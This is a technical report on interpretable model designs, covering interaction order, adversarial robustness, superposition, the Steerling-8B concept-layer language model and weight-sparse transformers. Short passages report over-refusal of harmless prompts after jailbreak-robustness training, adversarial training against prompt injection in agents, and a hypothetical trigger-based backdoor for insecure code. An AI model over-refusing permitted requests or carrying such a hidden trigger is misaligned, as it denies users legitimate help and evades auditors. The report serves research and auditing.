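An additive predictor over words may not lose much accuracy. Cagliyan and colleagues put the phrases they extracted from captions into a conventional CBM with a sparse linear predictor, limited to about five effective concepts per class. It scored 76.3% on CUB, almost as high as the transformer given full descriptions. However, this version computes its phrase scores from the image, so the scores could leak extra information, which the captions were meant to prevent.

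## Does robustness training reduce interactions?

Robustness training doesn't change a network's architecture, but some researchers have linked its success to a change in the network's interactions. The measurements so far suggest that the training changes which interactions a network relies on and makes them harder to disturb, but they don't show that it removes interactions or lowers their order.

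### Training against the worst small change

Neural networks can make mistakes after changes too small for a person to notice. An attacker who slightly adjusts every pixel of a photograph, in directions calculated from the network's own weights, can often make the network name the wrong object. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, give the standard formulation of training against such changes, which amounts to:

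min over w of the average of [ max over δ of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here w is the network's weights, x is an input, y is the correct answer, and δ is any change to x within an allowed range. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and each value can usually change by up to 8/255 of its full scale, or about 3%.

No formula gives the inner maximum exactly, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The program calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any pixel that has left the allowed range to that range, and repeats. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph.

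The formula contains no term for interactions, and a model without interactions can be fragile. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 8/255 moves the score by only 0.0003. Changing every pixel by that amount, each in the worst direction, moves it by 0.96, which may be enough to flip a decision. Robustness training would make this model sturdier by shrinking its weights, but the interaction order would stay at 1.

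Adding an interaction can make a score more or less sensitive. The three scores below all equal 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when both are 0. The table shows what happens when an attacker can change each input by 0.1.

| Score | Both at 1, each lowered | Both at 0, each raised |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2, no interaction | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0.99 | 0.19 |

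Of the three scores, the product is the least robust when both inputs are on and the most robust when both are off. The pattern is reversed for the last score. Evidence for any link between robustness and interactions therefore has to come from experiments.

### Contextual order

The experiments use a measure that differs from interaction order. Let v(S) be the model's score when it sees only the inputs in a set S, with all the others masked, meaning replaced by a baseline value. For two inputs i and j outside S, the joint effect is

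Δv(i, j, S) = v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)

This is the four-query formula from the start of the report, with the inputs in S switched on in all four queries. The multi-order interaction I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) is the average of Δv over all contexts S with exactly m inputs. The contextual order m is the number of other inputs present during the measurement, whether or not they affect the pair.

For the score v = xᵢxⱼ, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, Δv is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in every context. A purely pairwise model therefore has "high-order" interactions in this sense. The table compares this score with two that involve a third input, in a model with 30 inputs, all at 1.

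| Score | m = 0 | m = 7 | m = 14 | m = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xᵢxⱼ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| xᵢxⱼxₖ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| xᵢxⱼ − xᵢxⱼxₖ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the pair has a joint effect only if k is in the context, which happens a quarter of the time when the context is a random 7 of the 28 other inputs. In the third row, k cancels the pair's effect. The third row's score looks simpler than xᵢxⱼ by contextual order, because its interaction fades as the context grows, but it is more complex by interaction order.

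The same reasoning applies to any score of order 2. No third input can alter a pair's joint effect, so I⁽ᵐ⁾ is the same at every m. A network whose interactions are strong at low contextual orders and weak at high ones must therefore contain interactions among at least three inputs. So training a network to be "low-order" in the contextual sense doesn't make it similar to a GA2M.

The result also depends on the baseline. The main studies replace a masked input with its average value. If that average is 1/2, the pair xᵢxⱼ has a joint effect of 1/4 instead of 1. The three-way product gives the pair a joint effect of 1/8 even at m = 0, where it gave none with a baseline of 0. An input that equals its average shows no interaction. Masking also leaves blank patches in photographs, and a network's response to these may not reflect how it handles normal photographs.

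### What attacks disturb

The claim that robustness depends on interactions comes from Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*. They compared ordinary and robustness-trained versions of six image networks. They treated patches of each image as the inputs, and sampled contexts to keep the computation manageable.

In ordinary networks, attacks mainly disturbed interactions at high contextual orders. In ResNet-18, the average interaction with 95% of the other patches present fell from 0.01 to −0.059 under attack, while interactions with fewer than half the patches present changed little. This pattern partly follows from the measure, because at a low contextual order most of the image is masked, which removes most of the attacker's changes. Ren and colleagues similarly explain that high orders involve a larger context, all of which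 the attacker has altered.

In the robustness-trained networks, high-order interactions were more stable, and low and middle orders accounted for more of the damage. To explain this, Ren and colleagues measured how consistently each pair of patches pushes the network towards a category. They averaged the pair's joint effects across contexts, then divided the size of that average by the average size of the effects ignoring their signs. If a pair's effects in four contexts are +1, +1, +1 and −1, the ratio is 0.5/1 = 0.5. If all four are positive, it is 1.

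Networks trained for robustness had higher ratios, especially at low contextual orders. Ren and colleagues concluded that small groups of patches had become more specific to one category. If a few patches of a peacock's body are already strong evidence for "peacock", an attacker will struggle to combine them into evidence for "bicycle".

This is a change in what the interactions do, and the network may have as many interactions as before. The ratio gives at most a hint about interaction order. It equals 1 for any pairwise score, because the joint effect of two inputs is then the same in every context, so a rise in the ratio could mean that third inputs matter less. But it also equals 1 for the three-way product xᵢxⱼxₖ, because the joint effect of a pair is never negative there.

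Ren and colleagues also tried to repair attacked images by removing random pixels, which weakens high-order interactions the most. Replacing 30% of the pixels with the average of their surroundings corrected 44% of ResNet-18's errors. But the replacement also erases the attacker's changes to those pixels, so the recovery doesn't show that high-order interactions caused the errors.

### Suppressing chosen orders

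A more direct test is to change a network's interactions and see whether it becomes more robust. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren et al., 2021) introduced training losses for this purpose, and *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) extended the experiments.

They first measured interactions in ordinary networks for images, text, tables and three-dimensional shapes. The interactions were strong at low and high contextual orders and weak in the middle. The researchers explain this by the much larger number of possible contexts at middle orders. With 12 inputs, a pair has one context of size 0, one of size 10, and 252 of size 5. If the training signals from different contexts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel in the average.

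The order-suppressing loss works as follows:

1. Choose two fractions, r₁ and r₂. To suppress high orders, Deng and colleagues used 0.7 and 1.
2. Run the network on a random 70% of the inputs and again on all of them.
3. For each class, subtract 1/0.7 times the first score from the second.
4. Convert the differences into class probabilities, and penalise the network if these probabilities favour any class.

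The subtraction cancels the effects of individual inputs. If masked inputs count as 0, an input that adds 1 point contributes 0.7 points on average to the first run. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1, so the subtraction leaves 0. A product of two inputs is intact in about 0.7² = 49% of the first runs, so the subtraction leaves 1 − 0.49/0.7 = 0.3. It leaves 0.51 for a product of three inputs and 0.96 for a product of ten.

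The loss therefore penalizes real interactions, and does so more strongly for larger groups. But interactions of any size can survive if they cancel one another in the difference, or if they reduce the ordinary classification loss enough. A reviewer therefore can't establish a bound on interaction order from this loss, as they could from the construction of an additive model.

Deng and colleagues tested resistance to attack on two tabular datasets, census income (12 inputs) and the detection of commercials in television news (10 inputs). The networks had five or eight layers, with 100 neurons in each layer except the last. The table gives accuracy under a PGD attack.

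| Contextual orders favoured | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercials, 5 layers | Commercials, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42.4% | 44.7% | 29.8% | 28.9% |
| Ordinary training | 38.2% | 39.3% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| Middle | 15.9% | 18.1% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| High | 7.3% | 2.0% | 22.0% | 20.6% |

Suppressing high-order interactions helped in all four cases, by 2.8 to 5.3 points. That consistency is evidence for a link, but the gains are small, and none of these networks is robust in a useful sense. Both tasks have two possible answers, so a model that always gave the more common one would score at least 50% under any attack.

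The high-order networks collapsed more dramatically, but this isn't the exact reverse of the first result. In the 2021 paper, which reports the same figures, training also encouraged high-order interactions, so the added interactions may have done as much harm as the loss of low-order ones.

On images, the low-order networks fitted their training data less well but had a smaller gap between training and test performance. For AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10, suppressing high-order interactions raised the training loss from 0.004 to 0.093 and reduced the gap in loss from 0.580 to 0.384. The two effects roughly cancelled in test accuracy, which ranged from 1.6 points below to 2.7 points above that of ordinary networks across the six image comparisons in the 2021 paper.

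The low-order networks relied less on the overall layout of an image. They did about as well with random patches missing as with only the edges missing, whereas high-order networks did much better with the centre intact. A model that recognises objects from local details may be easier to explain, but it could fail at tasks that depend on how the parts fit together.

### Fragility from interference

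Some explanations of why small changes fool networks don't involve interactions between inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that many tiny effects add up, as in the weighted sum of 3,072 pixels. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to alter.

A more recent explanation starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others, which is called interference. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies interference in a small linear network that must pick the class with the most evidence.

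Suppose a network has to choose among four classes, with evidence x₁ to x₄, but has only two internal dimensions. It can store x₁ − x₃ in one and x₂ − x₄ in the other. The class scores are then x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂. If the evidence is 0.50, 0.45, 0 and 0, the network correctly picks class 1. If an attacker raises x₃ to 0.1, class 1 still has the most evidence, but its score falls to 0.40, below class 2's 0.45, so the network picks class 2.

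Each class score here is a sum of single-input terms, so its interaction order is 1. The mistake comes from the lack of space, and it rarely shows on normal data if inputs seldom contain evidence for both classes 1 and 3.

Stevinson and colleagues used the arrangement of the features to calculate the best attack, then compared it with the attacks that PGD found. The two matched closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

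In larger image networks, interference in the final layer predicted the attacks well when that layer was very narrow. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a deliberately narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

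Low interaction order and robustness are therefore separate properties, and a developer who wants both has to check each one. For an additive model, the developer can check robustness with the same bounds used to prove explanations.

### Are robust networks easier to interpret?

Several results from 2019 suggest that robustness-trained networks are easier to interpret. In an ordinary image network, a map of the pixels that most affect the score often looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that in robustness-trained networks, these maps follow parts of the image that people find meaningful. Engstrom and colleagues found that individual neurons in these networks were more likely to match a recognisable concept. Ren and colleagues qualify an earlier conclusion that robust networks learn the shapes of whole objects. Their measurements suggested that the networks learn local shapes.

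Robustness training may reduce interactions by reducing superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Robustness training made the networks store fewer features. In the pair of models they compared in detail, average interference was about half as strong in the robust model.

They then examined versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a short list of active features. With the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which leaves less of it unexplained for a reviewer.

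Gorton and Lewis treat the lower error as a sign of less superposition, but they can't measure superposition directly in a real network. The error could also be lower because robust networks discard fine detail, which leaves less to rebuild. Either change would help a reviewer, but the second would help because the network represents less.

PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of ResNet-18, from 126 on normal images to 351 on altered ones. A monitor could watch for such a jump, although an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to avoid causing one.

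These benefits apply to post-hoc explanation. Less interference doesn't imply a lower interaction order. For example, a single neuron that computes the product of 30 inputs has no other feature to interfere with, but its interaction order is 30.

### The price in accuracy

Robustness training usually makes a network less accurate on normal inputs. Papers often hide this loss by reporting a robust model's accuracy without that of a comparable ordinary model. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated this loss for 186 robust image models published between 2018 and 2024. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes.

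| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Loss against same architecture | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

All figures are averages, and the same-architecture comparison includes only models for which Bunzel found an exact match. That comparison better measures the loss from robustness training itself, because the best ordinary models are often larger or use more data. On ImageNet, it probably understates the loss a little, since the ordinary models it includes used older training recipes.

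The best robust models lose less accuracy. The ten most robust models for CIFAR-10 averaged 93.7% accuracy on normal images, 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary model. The most robust one scored 93.6% on normal images and 75.3% under attack.

Training for more robustness can greatly reduce accuracy on normal images while adding little robustness. In one example, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that training against larger changes to the images lowered accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under the strongest attack only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

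Gentler training methods can make models more robust with a smaller loss of performance on normal inputs. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests models that identify where a photograph was taken. Its method lowered two models' scores on normal photographs by 4.6 and 4.7 points, and under attack they still found the right place 47% and 55% of the time. Plain robustness training did better under attack but lowered scores on normal photographs by 14.3 and 13.0 points.

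Researchers still disagree about why robustness training reduces accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations: accuracy and robustness may conflict for some kinds of data, whatever the model, and networks may have to give up patterns that are useful but easy to alter. Gorton and Lewis add that if robustness requires less superposition, a network of a given size can represent fewer features. Deng and colleagues' low-order networks lost far less accuracy than robustness-trained networks usually do, but they also gained far less protection.

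For language models, robustness training usually has the narrower aim of making the model refuse harmful requests however an attacker words them. Its other answers need not stay the same. Words can't be changed by small amounts such as 3%, so many methods alter the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. The inner step finds changes that make a harmful answer more likely, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite those changes.

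Hu and colleagues tested continuous adversarial training (CAT), a standard method of this kind, and their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT). DAT also generates many natural rewordings of harmful requests. An attack in the table counts as successful if any of five techniques works. The knowledge score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The last column gives the share of XSTest requests the model answered. XSTest includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

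| Model | Successful attacks | Knowledge | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 100% | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 88% | 63.7% | 46.4% |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 36% | 63.9% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 78.9% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 93% | 78.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 18% | 77.3% | 46.4% |

The models kept nearly all their knowledge but became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Testing them only on exam questions would miss most of this loss in usefulness.

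Robustness training can make a model resist attacks without making it refuse many harmless questions. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gave extra weight to the attacks that a model handled worst. One version of Llama3-8B resisted every attack but answered only 65% of simple harmless questions, down from 100% before the training. Another version let 1.25% of attacks through and still answered every harmless question. These tests used only 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless questions, so each question is worth 2.5 percentage points. The harmless questions were also easier to tell apart from harmful ones than XSTest's prompts are.

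The loss can be larger for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks and must ignore malicious instructions hidden in what they read. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports the share of 97 ordinary tasks that two small models completed before and after training against such instructions. On one set of attacks, Qwen3-4B's completion rate fell from 61.9% to 54.6% with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, and to 49.5% with training on fixed examples. Llama-8B's rate fell from 40.2% to 29.9% and 15.5%, respectively.

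## Can language models be built this way, and at what cost?

A language model that only added up separate contributions from each word would misread phrases such as "never fails". Developers therefore let words interact freely and restrict some other part of the model. Steerling-8B, the largest of these models, computes its final scores as a sum over concepts. Other designs limit the connections between neurons or the number of neurons active at once. All of these designs make part of the computation easier to read, but their drawbacks range from modest to prohibitive, and none puts a useful limit on how many words can interact.

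### A layer of concepts before the output

The company Guide Labs released the weights of Steerling-8B, its language model with about 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how they built it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Most language models write one token at a time from left to right, but Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts as 64 masks, and the model fills in whichever token it is most confident about.

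As in other language models, a transformer turns the text into a list of numbers, h, for each position. An ordinary model then multiplies h by a list of fixed weights W_y to get the score of each possible token y. Steerling-8B inserts a concept layer before this step:

1. A small network reads h and gives each labelled concept an activation between 0 and 1.
2. Each labelled concept has its own learned vector. The layer multiplies each vector by its concept's activation and adds up the results, giving k.
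3. The layer does the same for a larger set of unlabelled concepts, which the model invents during training. This gives u.
4. Whatever k and u fail to reproduce is the residual, ε = h − k − u.

The score of token y is then

k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

k is a sum over concepts, so its contribution to the score is too. If a concept's vector adds 4 points to the score of the word "goal" at full strength, it adds 2 at an activation of 0.5. The finished model keeps only the 32 most active labelled concepts and the 128 most active unlabelled ones, so each score has at most 160 concept contributions, plus the residual.

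By definition, k + u + ε equals h, so the output step receives the same numbers as in an ordinary model. An ordinary model's h could also be split exactly, by picking some vectors and calling the remainder a residual. This model differs in its training, which rewards activations that match the labels, randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model can't rely on it, and penalises linear correlation between k and u. Early in training, the output step also receives the true labels in place of the predicted ones, which discourages leakage.

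The definition of the residual matters when someone edits the model. If a user sets a concept's activation to zero, the residual has to stay at its old value, because recomputing it would put back exactly what the user removed.

An earlier description, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, has no residual, so the output step receives only concepts, which would be a real bottleneck. But when Madsen and colleagues compared versions of a smaller model with and without the residual, the version without it was so much less capable that they kept the residual. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. These findings can both be true, since the post describes removing the residual from a finished model on selected tasks, but the team's decision to keep the residual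 is better evidence of how much it matters.

### Where the concepts come from

No existing library of concepts was broad enough to label a language model's training data, so the team built one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million distinct tags. A program sorted these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, and merged near-duplicates. A language model then named the remaining clusters. The final library has 33,732 labels, of which about 33,600 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and 8 concern alignment.

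These proportions limit what a safety auditor can do with the library. Most labels describe a passage's topic, and 38% fall under science. A concept for fraud should be active when the model writes a news report about fraud, but the labelling gives no reason to expect it to be active when the model is deceiving a user about something else. An auditor looking for deception has eight broad labels to work with, plus any unlabelled concepts that happen to be relevant.

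The names seem reasonable. Nine people read lists of words typical of the passages that carried a given label, but did not see the label. They found 55% of the lists recognisable as a single concept, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the library's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names people wrote and 2.72 for the name of a similar concept.

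This study tests the library, but even a good library doesn't guarantee that the model's variables match their labels. To test the variables, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens that its vector promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A concept could pass this test and still leak, because its activation could carry extra information even if its vector promotes the right words.

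The labels used in training are also rough. A separate, smaller model labeled the full training data, and its labels averaged 2.94 out of 5 for relevance. Each label indicates only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the language model has to learn which words express it.

### How much passes through labelled concepts?

The headline measure of whether the model uses its concepts is called concept contribution:

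(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For Steerling-8B, the average on held-out text is 0.876. This figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through the labelled ones. A model could score 0.876 using only labelled concepts or only unlabelled ones.

There are reasons to expect a large unlabelled share. Steerling-8B has about 101,000 unlabelled concepts, three times as many as labelled ones, and they are trained to capture everything in h that the true labels don't account for. The model also has to represent grammar, spelling and word order, and a library of topics covers little of this. Because the split is exact and the weights are public, anyone can measure the labelled share directly, and a reviewer should ask for that number before relying on the 0.876.

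People can try to name the unlabelled concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors, broken Unicode characters, and the word "you" in six languages. These concepts are part of the model's computation, but each name is a post-hoc explanation and needs the same checks as any other.

The absolute values in the formula can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose labelled concepts add 3 points to a token's score, unlabelled ones subtract 2.5, and the residual adds 0.5. The concept contribution is 5.5/6, or 92%, yet the residual supplies half of the final score of 1. If a rival token scores 0.8, the model writes this token instead only because of the residual.

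After the team trained the model to follow instructions, its concept contribution rose to 0.893, but the measure of overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts also rose, from 1.55 to 2.86. With more overlap, suppressing a labelled concept may remove only part of its influence, as with the bone-spur score and its side channel.

### What the layer leaves unrestricted

As in the bird classifiers, the model is additive only from the concepts onward, and each concept's activation can depend on any combination of words. Suppose someone trained a model to write insecure code only when a prompt names a particular company, year and programming language. The concept layer might show that a concept for software flaws raised the scores of the faulty lines, but it would not show the three conditions.

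Madsen and colleagues call their form of interpretability "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say that it doesn't make the whole model understandable.

Each sum also covers only one token at one step. The model feeds every token it writes back into the transformer, where that token can interact with all the others. A reviewer can therefore use the sums to account for each token's score, given what the model had already written, but not to explain how the model arrived at the whole answer.

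To trace an output back to the prompt, Steerling-8B measures how the score changes as each word goes from masked to visible. Blanking out a word normally gives a model an input unlike anything in its training, but Steerling-8B's diffusion training already includes masked words. However, its method, integrated gradients, also uses points between the mask and the word, which don't occur in training. Like SHAP, the method gives each word a single number, which can hide interactions.

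The concept vectors offer a way to correct the model as well as read it. Adding a concept's vector inside the transformer should push the text towards that concept. In tests on 72 random concepts, a language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the writing:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
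| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before special training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after special training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before the special training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model toward them. After the training, steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the writing was worse. The combined score was about the same as for prompting the earlier version of the model.

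### Does the cost grow with scale?

The paper's most important claim is that the concept layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as models get larger. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained many small left-to-right and diffusion models, each type with and without the concept layer, across three orders of magnitude of compute. For each of four compute budgets, they trained four to six sizes of model and estimated which size would give the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text. They then fitted a power law, in which the lowest loss is proportional to compute raised to some exponent. In a separate fit, they estimated the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited model size and data.

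| Family | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The exponents are more negative with the concept layer, so the concept models' loss falls faster as compute increases. A thousandfold increase in compute would lower the ratio of their loss to that of ordinary models by about 7% for left-to-right models and 12% for diffusion models. If this trend continued, the concept models would eventually have lower loss than ordinary models.

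The team doesn't believe that, with good reason. The library has the same number of concepts at every model size, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts concept models at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases, which makes their curve too steep.

But this explanation also weakens the main claim. If the curves mostly reflect recovery from a handicap, they can't show what the penalty will be once the handicap is gone. The recovery could mask either a fixed penalty or one that grows slowly. The results do rule out a penalty that grows quickly over the range tested, which is valuable because many people expected one.

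The estimated loss floors add little. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval for the floor runs from 0.14 to 2.47. For ordinary diffusion models, the estimate is 2.66, which is probably wrong. Steerling-8B has already reached a loss of 2.72, so a floor of 2.66 would mean that an ordinary diffusion model of unlimited size could beat it by only 0.06.

For left-to-right models, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.528 without concepts and 0.621 with them, and the two intervals don't overlap. With a thousand times the compute, the best ordinary model would be about 38 times larger, and the best concept model about 73 times larger. The paper counts this among the changes it calls small, but it looks larger in practical terms.

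The more flexible fit predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. It gave 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability than predicted. A plain power law was further off, at 2.25. The flexible fit's accuracy shows that developers can plan a large concept model from small ones, but it doesn't measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, because both the prediction and the result are for models that have the layer.

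The paper also reports that interpretability improves with scale, but how far concept contribution would rise depends on the curve fitted to the data. A curve based on compute alone rises towards 1, but it explains only half of the variation among the diffusion models, and its prediction of 0.915 for Steerling-8B was too high. A fit that treats model size and data separately explains 88% of the variation and levels off at 0.864, with an interval of 0.852 to 0.882. By that fit, the residual would still make up about 14% of the total however large the model became, unless developers also changed the training to suppress it.

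If the concept library stayed the same size, the concept layer would take up less than 1% of the parameters in a frontier model. But the team hopes to reach millions of concepts. A library thirty times as large, with about a million labelled concepts, would make the layer about as large as the rest of an 8-billion-parameter model.

### How capable is Steerling-8B?

The benchmarks compare Steerling-8B with other teams' models of similar size. The base model was trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version was also trained to answer requests. The two columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

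| Model | Base model, average of 7 tests | Instruction-tuned, average of 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base version of Steerling-8B as within about 10% of its peers, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The peers average 57.8, and Steerling-8B is 6.2 points, or about 11%, behind. After instruction tuning, the peers average 45.4, and the gap grows to 11.8 points, or 26%. LLaDA, another diffusion model, is ahead of Steerling-8B by 10 points before instruction tuning and 21 points after it.

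None of these gaps shows how much the concept layer alone hurts performance, because Steerling-8B had less compute and some of its weaknesses came from other decisions. The team masked too much of the text late in training, and the score on the MMLU exam fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. A further 150 billion tokens of training repaired much of this damage, raising MMLU from 29.8% to 46.4%. A fair test would compare Steerling-8B with a model that had the same data, compute and training mistakes but no concept layer. The scaling study makes this kind of comparison, but only for small models.

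Training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations. Frontier models can take more than 10²⁵, over a hundred times as many, and no one has tested whether the layer would still work at that scale, or in agents that plan and use tools. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in positive results, because in June 2026 it launched a platform built on the model. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents the platform as a remedy for black-box AI. The model's weights are public, so outsiders can repeat many of the measurements, which partly offsets the conflict of interest.

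### Earlier concept layers for text

*From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers have only just begun to treat concepts as part of a language model's basic design, alongside choices such as how it splits text into tokens. The main earlier model with labelled concepts is CB-LLM, from 2025. Its concept sets were narrow, covering categories such as world, sport, business and technology for a dataset of news articles. Steerling-8B's concept library is thousands of times larger, but both models need an unlabelled channel to write fluent text.

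Backpack language models, from 2023, add up "sense vectors" instead of named concepts. According to the survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues, each word in the vocabulary has several of these vectors, which represent different meanings and don't change with the context. The model's output is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the text. A reader can inspect each vector, but a transformer computes the weights from the whole text, so the words still interact in determining the weights. Codebook Features, from 2024, forces a model's internal states to be combinations of entries from a learned list. This needs no human labels, but researchers have tested it only on fairly small language models.

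### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code so that most of the models' weights, the numbers that connect one part of the network to another, are exactly zero. After each ordinary training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places.

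To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

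One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head, the part of a transformer that looks up information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second.
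3. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

This circuit depends on an interaction, since the type of mark matters only where the model has detected a mark. Sparse weights can make such interactions small enough to understand, but they don't remove them or limit the interaction order. If each neuron reads from three others, a neuron can depend on up to 9 inputs after two layers and 6,561 after eight. Attention can also draw on any earlier word.

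Reading a circuit can reveal how a model will fail. In another task, a model had to decide whether one or two closing brackets should follow a list. Its circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. The complete model did make that mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

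Explaining each circuit by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team chose circuits that looked simple. The bracket circuit's 6 channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance. In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other jobs.

### What sparsity costs

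For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights can have both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while language models in everyday use have billions.

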